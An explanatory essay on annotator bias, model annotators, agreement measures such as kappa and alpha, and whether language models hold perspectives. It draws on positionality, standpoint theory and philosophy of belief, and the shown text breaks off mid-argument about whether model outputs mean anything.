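# Do AI Models Hold Perspectives? Model Bias Compared with Annotator Bias

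## Background: how people and models label text

Much of what computers do with language depends on labels. For example, an automatic filter for offensive posts learns from posts in which the offensive ones have already been marked. People used to do this labeling, but it is increasingly done by language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting which words come next.

Suppose five people rate how offensive a post is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The post, "you people are animals lol", appears under a video of football supporters singing on a train. The five ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. One person reads the post as a compliment between fans. Another has heard "you people" and "animals" in hostile settings too often to be reassured by the "lol". All five understood the scale and chose the rating they intended. A language model given the same post and scale rates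 it 2.

The person who answered 5 can defend the rating by explaining what such remarks have meant in their life. The model's 2 comes from a training process, and it is not obvious whether it amounts to a position on what is offensive or only a regularity in the output. A separate question is whether the model is biased in the way a person is. If the annotator who answered 5 rates many such posts highly, and people of similar background do the same, researchers call this annotator bias, meaning systematic differences in labels that are associated with who the annotator is and not with the text alone. Over thousands of posts, a model's ratings may also lean towards those that one group of people would give. A model could be biased in this way without holding a point of view, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees above the true temperature is biased without having an opinion.

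### From posts to a dataset

An annotator is a person who labels texts or rates a model's answers, producing data for training or testing. In the usual process, as Cambo and Gergle (2022) describe it in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, a data scientist designs a labelling task, sends it to crowd workers, checks how far they agree, reduces their answers to one label per text, and trains and tests a model on the result. Every step involves a choice, and together these choices shape what Cambo and Gergle call "model positionality", a model's social and cultural position relative to the people who build it, label its data, use it or are affected by its decisions.

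The wording of the instructions determines what a label means. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) contrast two ways of asking for labels. Annotators asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" give their own judgement, so their answers work like a survey of beliefs. Annotators asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given detailed guidelines are meant to put their own views aside and apply one belief that somebody else has written down. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs this second kind of label. If the guidelines for the football post classed comparing people to animals as offensive whatever the tone, the five annotators might agree almost completely without any of them having changed their mind. Guidelines never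 cover every post, though, so annotators still have to use personal judgement on the rest.

How much this matters depends on the task. Rating offensiveness and detecting hate speech, harassment or sentiment are subjective tasks, meaning that informed, careful people can disagree about the right label. Some cases in these tasks are still clear, and annotators disagree on a few cases even in tasks that seem objective, such as marking the parts of speech in a sentence.

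Dataset builders then have to recruit people to label the texts. Many use online platforms that pay small sums per task, while others hire trained experts or members of the community that the texts concern. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) treat recruitment as one of the decisions that shape a dataset before labeling begins. A platform that works only on desktop computers excludes people who have only a phone. Workers who fear losing their pay have a reason to give the answers they think the client wants.

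Any one annotator may be tired or careless, so dataset builders collect several labels for each text, though rarely from every annotator. The Gab Hate Corpus, for example, contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 86,529 labels from 18 annotators, with at least three labels per post. In a grid with a row for each post and a column for each annotator, more than four-fifths of the cells would be empty.

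Most training methods expect one label per text, so the builders aggregate several annotators' labels into one. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) lists majority vote, averaging, and a ruling by an expert as the common ways to do this. The result is called the "gold label" or "ground truth".

Suppose five annotators rate a post 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 for offensiveness, but the dataset needs a yes or a no. If a rating of 3 or more counts as "offensive", the ratings become no, no, no, yes and yes, and the majority label is "not offensive". A post that all five rated 1 would get the same label. Averaging keeps a little more information. The mean of 2.8 shows that somebody objected, but four 3s and a 2 also average 2.8, and those annotators nearly agree.

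A lost vote does little harm if the losing side changes from post to post, but it matters more if the same people lose each time. Suppose D and E share an experience that makes them hear "you people" as a threat, and they vote yes on thirty posts where A, B and C vote no. The final labels then leave out a view that two-fifths of the annotators held consistently. As Davani and colleagues point out, the labels may also contradict one another. If different annotators receive a post with the same phrase, the vote can go the other way, even though each person was consistent. Later users can't always recover the split, because most datasets include only the aggregated labels, a practice that *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) criticises.

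Aggregation is still useful for correcting mistakes. If E had meant to click 1 and hit 5, it would be right to outvote E, and when annotators are applying a written policy, a label that differs from the rest is usually a mistake. But voting treats error and disagreement the same way, so some researchers delay it. Davani and colleagues train one model to predict each annotator's label separately, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. Both approaches produce a single label only at the end, if one is needed.

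The builders then divide the labelled texts into two parts. They train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on one part and test it on the other by counting how often its output matches the label. The labels in both parts normally come from the same voting process, so a classifier that reproduced the judgement of D and E perfectly would score zero on their thirty posts.

### How a language model comes to give labels

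A classifier of this kind learns one task from one set of labels. A general language model goes through a longer training process, and people's judgements influence it at several points.

In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines this as maximising the sum, over every position in a text, of log P(next token | all the tokens before it). This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow requests well. Shown the football post, it might write the next comment under the video. People no longer write all of the pretraining text. The data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, include about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text alongside web pages, code and scientific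 literature.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on instructions paired with good responses, often written by people. The model learns to imitate the responses. An instruction-tuned model given the post and the question "How offensive is this, from 1 to 5?" will normally produce a number.

The next stage is training on human preferences, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation, a more recent alternative, trains the language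 model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers use preference training partly because no single response is the correct one to imitate for qualities such as politeness or harmlessness.

The people who compare responses are called annotators, and their comparisons are called labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the statistical problem as inferring a hidden reward function from judgements that are noisy and may differ from person to person. If six raters in ten prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, an ordinary reward model learns to score the blunt answer somewhat higher. The score aggregates the raters' judgements. Unlike the result of a majority vote, it depends on the size of the majority, but it doesn't record who the other four raters were.

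A model annotator is a language model that labels or rates text in place of a person, which it can do once it can follow instructions. The user writes a prompt containing the text, the criteria and the scale, sometimes with a few worked examples. The model returns a label or score and, on request, an explanation. It may rate one text at a time, compare two, or rank a list. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish three purposes: evaluating other models' output, giving feedback that improves a model in training, and building datasets. When this feedback replaces human comparisons in preference training, the model being trained can pick up the annotator's slant, which is its systematic tendency to favour some viewpoints.

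Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people labeling text, to people checking labels that a model has proposed, to models labeling with nobody checking. When five people rate a post, each rating comes from a person with a different history, whereas five ratings from one model are samples from the same system, and any variation among them isn't disagreement between people.

### Measuring agreement

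Researchers compare a model with annotators, or annotators with each other, by measuring how similar their labels are. The obvious measure, percentage agreement (the share of texts given the same label by both), is misleading because some agreement comes by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two annotators who each put 95 per cent of items in one category and 5 per cent in the other. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent of items on average, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be worse than chance.

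Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. If we treat the items as posts, Meg marks the second and ninth as offensive, and Owen marks the first three and the sixth.

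Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten posts: both mark the second as offensive and five others as not offensive. Meg marks two posts in ten as offensive and Owen four. Two people marking posts at random at those rates would both choose "offensive" with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and both choose "not offensive" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so they would agree 56 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09, which means Meg and Owen agree only slightly more than chance would predict.

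Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, D, with the disagreement expected by chance, E: α = 1 − D/E. Here D is 0.4. E is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all twenty, six "offensive" and fourteen "not offensive", differ, which is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives alpha and kappa as equivalent for two annotators and unordered categories, but their values differ slightly because kappa uses each person's own rate of marking, while alpha pools the labels.

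Alpha is useful for subjective tasks because it works with any number of annotators, allows for many missing labels, and can weight disagreements by their size. On a five-point scale with squared differences, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, while one between 1 and 5 counts as 16. There is no settled threshold for good enough agreement, although many papers use conventional bands.

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient, the usual version, divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 whenever one set is a rising straight-line function of the other, so adding a constant to every rating in one set doesn't change it. Suppose a person rates five posts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although they give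 no post the same rating. If both flag posts rated 3 or higher, the person flags two and the model flags four. A model can therefore correlate highly with its annotators and still be much stricter or more lenient than they are.

Agreement, however carefully corrected, also doesn't establish that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. A model that matched A, B and C on every post would agree perfectly with the majority label, but it would disagree with both D and E on all thirty posts that divided the annotators.

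## Bias, slant and position: what each word claims

Whether that model is biased depends on whether one compares it with the majority label or with D and E.

### Bias needs a standard

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its average output minus the true value. In the wider sense, bias is systematic deviation from whatever standard the speaker has in mind:

bias = average output − standard

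Because bias is an average, one wrong answer is not a bias, and errors that cancel out give a bias of zero, however large they are. Suppose the pattern in the football post, which five people rated 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 and the model rated 2, held over thousands of posts. The model's bias would depend on what its ratings were compared with, though the ratings stayed the same. It would be zero against the median annotator, −0.8 against the mean of 2.8, and −2.5 against D and E, who average 4.5. Against a written policy that put every comparison of people to animals at 5, it would be −3.

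In computing, "bias" usually also implies a moral judgment. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, trace this to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Deciding what is unfair requires a standard of fairness, and there are several. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, lists equal treatment, demographic proportionality, individual desert, historical repair, need and expected welfare. He adds that even the purely statistical standards can't always be met together.

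For example, suppose 50 of 100 posts by one group are toxic, and 10 of 100 by another. A classifier catches 80 per cent of the toxic posts in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 45 posts, of which 40 are toxic. In the second it flags 17, of which 8 are toxic, so most of the flagged posts in that group are harmless. The classifier treats the groups alike if the standard is equal error rates, but not if the standard is that a flagged post should be equally likely to be toxic in either group.

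When nobody names the standard, two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is biased, and neither can say what would count as fixing it. The omission is common. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of bias. A default standard can also hide the real dispute. If a platform requires users to register under their "real" names, researchers could measure whether its checks reject some ethnic groups' names more often, and equalise the rates, without anyone asking what a real name is, who decides, or whether the platform needs the rule.

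The word "slant" describes a pattern without implying that it is wrong. Identifying a slant still requires a comparison, since a model leans towards A, B and C only in relation to D and E, but it doesn't require showing that the model should lean differently.

### Location and standpoint

"Positionality" is the social and cultural place from which someone sees and judges. The idea comes from feminist philosophy of science, and Cambo and Gergle trace it to a 1988 essay by Donna Haraway. In their summary, Haraway was dissatisfied both with the view that reduced science to rhetoric in the pursuit of power and with feminist empiricism, which held that science would become objective if researchers included women and worked more precisely. She thought feminist empiricism repeated the "god trick", her term for presenting knowledge as if it came from no particular observer. Her alternative, situated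 knowledge, starts from vision. People always see from a particular place, and some history brought them there. An observer who accounts for that place gives others a way to check the observation, and so can be more objective than one who claims to be neutral.

Sandra Harding similarly called for "strong objectivity." She argued that research should examine researchers' background beliefs, and that a method that ignores them achieves only weak objectivity. Neither Haraway nor Harding held that one view is as good as another.

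Standpoint theory, which grew up alongside these ideas, separates two things that are easy to run together. A social location is simply a person's place in society. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) describes it by characteristics such as race, gender, class, nationality, religion and age. Everyone has one without trying. A standpoint takes work. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, set out the three claims that standpoint theorists generally share:

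- What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- A standpoint is a set of resources for knowing, such as concepts and habits of attention, which people achieve together by reflecting on oppression and resisting it.
- The standpoints of marginalised groups can give those who hold them better knowledge of some subjects.

Their example is a Black woman in the United States who recognises that the phrase "strong Black woman", which sounds like a compliment, can work as a harmful stereotype. She recognises this because she has acquired the relevant concepts, and belonging to the group would not have been enough. Outsiders can also acquire these concepts by taking part in the group's own inquiry.

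A labelling project that recruits annotators by gender and race gets people in a range of social locations, but not necessarily people with standpoints. Standpoints depend on what annotators have worked out about their situation, which a demographic form doesn't record. The claim that standpoints bring an advantage is the most contested of the three, but Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that much of the case for diverse annotators doesn't depend on it. People in different situations have met different evidence, and that alone is a reason to consult them.

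### From people to models and datasets

In 2022, Cambo and Gergle applied positionality to models. Their "model positionality" is a relation between a model and the people around it, so a model can be closer to some of them than to others. On this account, one finds a model's position by comparing its behaviour with that of people doing the same task.

Cambo and Gergle describe how an annotator labels with an "annotator fingerprint". A program sorts the words in a collection of comments into topics. For each annotator, it then adds up how much of each topic appears in the comments that person gave each label. This produces a grid with topics as rows and labels as columns. A classifier can have a grid too. Comparing grids works even for two annotators who never saw the same comment. Cambo and Gergle also cluster the grids to find groups who label alike, which they call position mining.

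Fingerprints do not start from demographic groups, since a group may not have a clear position. In one dataset of toxic comments, women agreed with one another less than men did, so it was hard to say what the women's position was. Some models trained only on women's labels made predictions closer to the men's labels. Fingerprints avoid that problem, but they record only which labels go with which topics. A classifier that reacts to swear words could have the same fingerprint as a person with a considered view of harassment.

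*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the concept of positionality to datasets, which take on a position through choices of source, language and annotators. The paper also separates social bias, which exists in society before a system is built, from design bias, which comes from the builders' choices and makes a system work better for some populations than for others. A model that associates men with doctors and women with nurses reproduces a social bias, while a captioning system that fails to transcribe women's speech has a design bias. In another of the paper's examples, researchers in the United States start with American comments and build a toxicity detector that misses "presstitute", an insult used in India.

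In that last example, the detector is biased when judged by the standard that it should work equally well for Indian and American users, and the researchers' positionality helps explain how it became biased.

### The argument for replacing "bias"

Murray-Rust and colleagues want more than a division of labour. They argue that "bias" is the wrong basic term for language models and that "positionality" should take its place. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

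1. Bias is deviation from a standard, so a charge of bias needs one.
2. When a language model produces open-ended text, nothing outside the text supplies a standard.
3. People receive that text as if the model were speaking.
4. Speech always comes from somewhere.
5. So it is better to ask where a model speaks from than whether it is biased.

The need for a standard is hard to dispute, but it doesn't favour "positionality" in particular. Someone who lacks a standard can use "slant", which assumes nothing about speakers or places. The case for "positionality" therefore depends on what it adds to "slant".

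Some standards do apply to open-ended text, so the claim that it has none is too strong. A model can get the dates wrong in a biography, and it fails a test of equal treatment if it writes a poem praising one politician but refuses to write one praising a rival. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that researchers can measure bias in limited cases, such as by checking which pronouns a model puts into a template, but they say that in general use there is no decision to audit and no alternative output for comparison. An assessor can often create the alternative, though, by changing the prompt. Neuman proposes doing this with invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated income, state of health and exposure to risk. If replacing the invented names with familiar demographic ones changes the model's decision while the circumstances stay the same, the names are affecting the decision.

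A weaker version of the claim is still true. No single standard applies to open-ended text, so an assessor has to choose one and defend the choice. Even that is difficult for some writing, such as satire, because nobody knows what an unslanted satire would look like and readers value satire for its voice.

The claim that people treat models as speakers is plausible for chatbots, which write "I" and answer in one confident voice. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the confidence an interface expressed changed how much people relied on it, regardless of its accuracy. The claim is much weaker for a model annotator that returns a column of numbers to a spreadsheet. It is also a claim about audiences, and people can treat something as a speaker when it isn't one.

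The step to "somewhere" is the weakest. Murray-Rust and colleagues take the idea that nobody can say anything without a position from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who was writing about people. To extend it to text that people merely treat as speech, they point out that a particular corpus, group of raters, company specification and prompt all shape the text. That is true, but it shows only that the text has an origin, as a thermometer does. An origin starts to look like a position when the output favours one side of a question on which informed people differ, and the origin helps to explain why. On this reading, a model's positionality is its slant, together with the history of that slant and its distance from various groups of people. The term then conveys more than "slant" does, and it doesn't depend on the model speaking.

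A model's position may also change with context. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. They allow for this by treating a model's positionality as layered and partly made in the conversation. This makes the concept fit the evidence better, but it was introduced mainly to help people locate and contest a model's position, and both are harder when the position changes with the prompt.

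Murray-Rust and colleagues raise the ethical objection that their own work applies a concept made by and for marginalised people to corporate machinery. They reply that standpoint theorists used the concept to explain why some people, including Black women, receive less credibility than they deserve, and that the same tools can show why language models receive more than they deserve. The reply works for location, since Haraway also asked who stands behind a supposedly neutral voice, but it would not work for standpoint. A standpoint comes from reflection and resistance, and nothing in a model's training corresponds to these, so crediting a model with one would grant it an authority that people had to earn.

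A further objection is that a position needs an owner. "Position" can mean a place that someone occupies or a view that someone takes and defends, and the case that models have positions is much stronger in the first sense. Murray-Rust and colleagues list six features of positionality, including that someone owns the position and that holding it carries a risk, because others can challenge the holder. They concede that models fall short on these two. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the system producing the text forms no beliefs, weighs no evidence and has nothing at stake. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* avoids the problem by analysing outputs only as if they reflected acts of a knower.

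Murray-Rust and colleagues place accountability with the people and organisations around the model. That gives users someone to complain to. It also means that if a company has to defend a chatbot's answers, the company holds the view and the model is only where that view appears. Their argument doesn't depend on whether a model could hold a belief of its own.

### Nowhere, everywhere, somewhere

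Murray-Rust and colleagues contrast their "somewhere" with two other accounts. They attribute the view from nowhere to the companies that sell models, and say these companies present their models as even-handed, apolitical tools with some remaining bias to reduce. Even-handedness is a more modest aim than having no viewpoint, and one can test for it. But somebody has to decide which opinions deserve even-handed treatment, since few people would want a chatbot to be even-handed about slavery.

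Neuman's idea of the view from everywhere begins with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religion. Real people can't forget these things. Neuman suggests that a language model may approach impartiality from the opposite direction, by accumulating representations of a great many identities without living any of them, since it had no childhood and pays no taxes.

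Neuman offers this as a hypothesis. Impartial-sounding text could come from reasoning like that of Rawls's choosers, but it could also come from averaging the training text, from repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or from later training that rewards talk of fairness and inclusion. The prose might look the same in every case. The training text is also not a fair sample of humanity, because affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more of it, and marginalised groups often appear in it through outsiders' descriptions.

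Even a complete collection of viewpoints would leave open how to weigh them. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units of welfare each and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 7. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of the ten and maximises expected welfare would choose the first policy, because its average is 9.1. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls did, would choose the second. Neuman credits the economist John Harsanyi with showing, more generally, that not knowing who one will be leads to Rawls's principles only with further assumptions about risk and rational choice. A model's recommendation of either policy therefore implies some way of weighing people's interests, even if nobody chose it.

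For Murray-Rust and colleagues, Neuman's everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". The two papers are closer than the phrase suggests, since Neuman also holds that a model with no human identity still has a cultural location. He adds that an ordinary chatbot gains and loses nothing by its advice, so self-interest can't make it partial. The selection of its training text and the interests of the company that trained it still can.

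### A spam filter, a toxicity classifier and a chatbot

A spam filter can be judged by whether it blocks only the messages its recipient doesn't want. If it blocks one in a hundred legitimate messages from native English writers and six in a hundred from everyone else, it is biased by the standard of equal error rates, and the engineers know what to fix. They might trace the fault to training mail from American offices, so positionality has some use in explaining the bias. People disagree about whether charity appeals and newsletters are spam, but each person can adjust their own filter, so no one has to accept anyone else's answer.

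A toxicity classifier makes one decision about a post for everybody. If a platform has a detailed written policy, the policy can serve as the standard. Otherwise someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Cambo and Gergle imagine a data scientist who finds that a cluster of annotators regularly marks African-American English as toxic, and who gives their labels less weight or none. The data scientist has a good reason, because a classifier trained on those labels would silence people for their dialect. Such a classifier is biased by the standard that speakers of different dialects should be treated equally. But removing that bias means siding with some annotators against others, and "position" describes that choice better than "correction" does. Cambo and Gergle would have the data scientist document the choice.

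A chatbot may be asked several kinds of question about abortion in one conversation. A question about the legal time limit in a given country has a right answer. If the user asks for a speech for each side, the response can be judged by whether the two speeches are equally good. "Is abortion wrong?" has no agreed standard for judging the answer. The model might answer yes or no, refuse, or survey the arguments. Even the survey, which sounds the most neutral, has to put one argument first and use either "fetus" or "unborn child". Neuman warns that a single moderate answer can hide how people's judgements cluster around incompatible values, and that a vocabulary of rights, tolerance and harm reduction may itself belong to one moral tradition.

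A critic who calls the survey biased must explain what an unbiased one would contain, while a critic who calls it slanted only needs to show that such answers regularly lean one way. Describing the model's position also involves saying whose views the answers resemble, whose they neglect, and how that came about. None of this means the answer is a view that the chatbot has taken and would defend.

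### Should developers state their position?

Social scientists sometimes publish positionality statements, which describe their background and relation to the subject. In 2025 Conti and Seele proposed something similar for AI. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that, under this proposal, programmers would set out their assumptions and political biases, and users would receive an "AI positionality statement" describing the inherited and remaining biases that might skew the output.

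Positionality statements have a discouraging record among researchers. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reviewed those in papers at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Researchers often disclosed who they were without explaining how it had affected their work, and they rarely reflected on their ties to industry. An AI company's statement would be missing a lot if it left out the company's commercial interests. *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* argues that publicly acknowledging privilege can put the privileged back at the centre and relieve their guilt. The corporate equivalent would be a statement that wins users' trust while the product stays the same.

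*Positionality and Its Problems* makes the more basic objection that authors have to describe their position from within it, so their statement leaves out whatever the position prevents them from seeing. This is less damaging for models than for people, because outsiders can test a model's output on a large scale without relying on its makers' self-knowledge. But it still limits what a statement can do alone. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a corpus of web text. Its builders meant to filter out harmful content, and an honest account of their intentions would not have mentioned that the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

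Statements about a model's position are more informative when the developer has chosen that position openly. Te Hiku Media builds language models for Māori, and its licence puts the Māori community in charge of the corpus, so a user who objects to how the models treat the language knows whom to ask.

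## What it would take for a model to hold a perspective

Someone who says that a chatbot "thinks abortion should be legal" may mean only that its answers lean that way, or may mean that it holds this view and ought to defend it. The list below includes these two claims and two that lie between them, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. Slant: the outputs favour one view. The evidence is a lean across many questions or texts, measured against a named comparison.
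2. Stability: the lean survives a change of context. The evidence is the same lean after someone rewords the question, reorders the options, switches language or puts a different conversation in front of it.
3. Belief: the system has states that work like beliefs or values, and these states explain the lean. The evidence is successful prediction in new kinds of task. If a chatbot values free speech, that should show in its advice on running a forum as well as in its survey answers. An internal state that changed both together would be stronger evidence still.
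4. Ownership: the system holds the view as its own and can answer for it. The evidence would be that it gives the reasons that really produced its answer, yields to good objections but not to mere insistence, and has something to lose by being wrong.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a slant and is stable, because it turns the heating on below 20 and off above it no matter who is in the room. Whether it "prefers" 20 degrees in any further sense depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

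### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal fact that observers can only make good guesses about. On the second, which he calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own position takes something from both. It rests on the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If these predictions reliably succeed, the thing has beliefs. Dennett holds that this is an objective fact about the thing, but that only someone using the intentional stance can see it.

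Dennett is willing to take this stance even towards a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a "unity condition", under which we should attribute beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looking for food does many different things in response to many different sights and smells, and no chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. We can explain them together by what the animal wants and thinks, which the chemistry leaves out. One simple mechanism explains all of a thermostat's switching, so attributing preferences to it adds nothing.

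This condition can be used to test a model annotator. Suppose a model rates a post as offensive whenever it contains one of forty words. The word list explains the ratings without attributing a view to the model. But suppose the model also gives high ratings to sarcastic and misspelled insults that compare people to animals, tones them down when a user wants a post rewritten, and advises another user against sending one. A word list can't explain all of this behavior. Next-token prediction can, but it also explains everything else the model does. The best explanation available might then be that the model treats comparing people to animals as degrading.

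Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to argue that models may have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their evidence is "novel reference", in which a model invents a name for something and then uses it, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier text. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, and agrees that novel reference is evidence for these states if interpretationism is true, should become more confident that models have them. For example, a reader might give interpretationism a 30 per cent chance of being true, and think that if it is true the evidence raises the probability that models have beliefs from 20 to 60 per cent. If nothing else changes, the reader's overall confidence that models have beliefs should rise by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points.

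Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, has a different account, on which a belief resembles a personality trait. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. The machinery behind these dispositions doesn't matter. The feelings do, so a system without conscious experience would be at most an in-between case. To discuss machines without first settling whether they are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", which leaves the feelings out. A language model believes* something if it

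- consistently affirms it when a user asks directly;
- often states it, or something that fits with it, when it bears on another topic;
- rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or professes ignorance;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- keeps all this up unless it receives contrary evidence.

Models from early 2025 often failed to answer consistently. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes neither. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began its reply with iron and ended it with cobalt. Schwitzgebel found the models very stable on widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Better models should answer the chemistry question consistently. The choice between waffles and eggs is closer to a matter of perspective,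 because no amount of extra knowledge would settle which answer to give.

Some philosophers think that even perfect consistency would not be enough for a model to hold a perspective. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that models have internal states that represent the world, but argues that these may still not be beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state whose function is to predict the next word succeeds if the word was likely, whether or not it was true. Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar similarly argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* that thinking requires responding rationally to evidence. One reply is that developers also train models to be accurate. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that suitable fine-tuning can give a model's outputs a descriptive function. This reply works well for factual questions, such as what the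 capital of France is, but less well for "Is abortion wrong?", where preference training rewards the answer that raters like best and nobody checks whether it is true.

### The actor who always plays the same part

Behaviour can also lead us to attribute a belief to the wrong believer. Imagine an actor who has played the same hanging judge every night for thirty years, improvising the lines. The judge favours harsh sentences in every theatre and every scene, and regulars in the audience can predict the verdict in a case they have never heard. This behaviour passes the tests for slant, stability and belief, but the belief in hanging belongs to the character, while the actor votes against it.

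When an actor plays a judge, we can find out whether the actor shares the judge's opinions because the performance eventually ends. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the performance masks the actor's own dispositions, which reappear afterward. If the actor lived the part day and night, with no private doubts, Schwitzgebel's account would give no reason to deny that the actor had come to share the judge's opinions. For a chatbot, much therefore depends on whether it ever stops performing and shows different dispositions.

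Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describe a chatbot as playing a character, and warn against crediting the underlying system with the character's beliefs. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, so it had never settled on one. The comparison with an actor fails here, because an actor has opinions apart from the role, while the system underlying the chatbot may have only a capacity to produce more characters.

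*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to values. A model can express many perspectives, and which one it expresses depends on the context, even when the context has no obvious connection with values. On this view, a questionnaire measures the model and the context together. The model as a whole would fail the test of stability, though a perspective might still be stable within one kind of context.

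The persona account gives the chatbot something closer to a settled character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises the account as follows. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and post-training (instruction tuning and preference training) selects and refines one, usually called the Assistant. If this is right, the Assistant could have beliefs in Dennett's sense even though the network can also produce characters who disagree with it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on whether the world is good, safe and alive. The base model answered much as people do, while the post-trained version gave bleaker answers. Post-training therefore changed the answers, but not necessarily by selecting a character, since it could also have shifted them one at a time.

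Lopez-Sola and colleagues think that a persona is only part of what matters. Two equally helpful Assistants might differ over whether people are naturally selfish. If a user asked whether to give somebody a second chance, one would encourage forgiveness and the other caution. The researchers call such assumptions beliefs in a functional sense, meaning that treating the model as if it had them helps explain and predict its behavior. They leave open whether these are beliefs in the full human sense.

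Whether a model holds a perspective may also depend on the larger system it is part of. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ties belief to behaviour and points out that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as these systems become more sophisticated, but that it doesn't yet fully apply to a simple chatbot. On this approach, two products built on the same model but with different instructions, memory and tools could hold different beliefs, if they hold any.

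### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

So far the outputs have counted as saying something, whether or not anyone believes it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these.
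3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

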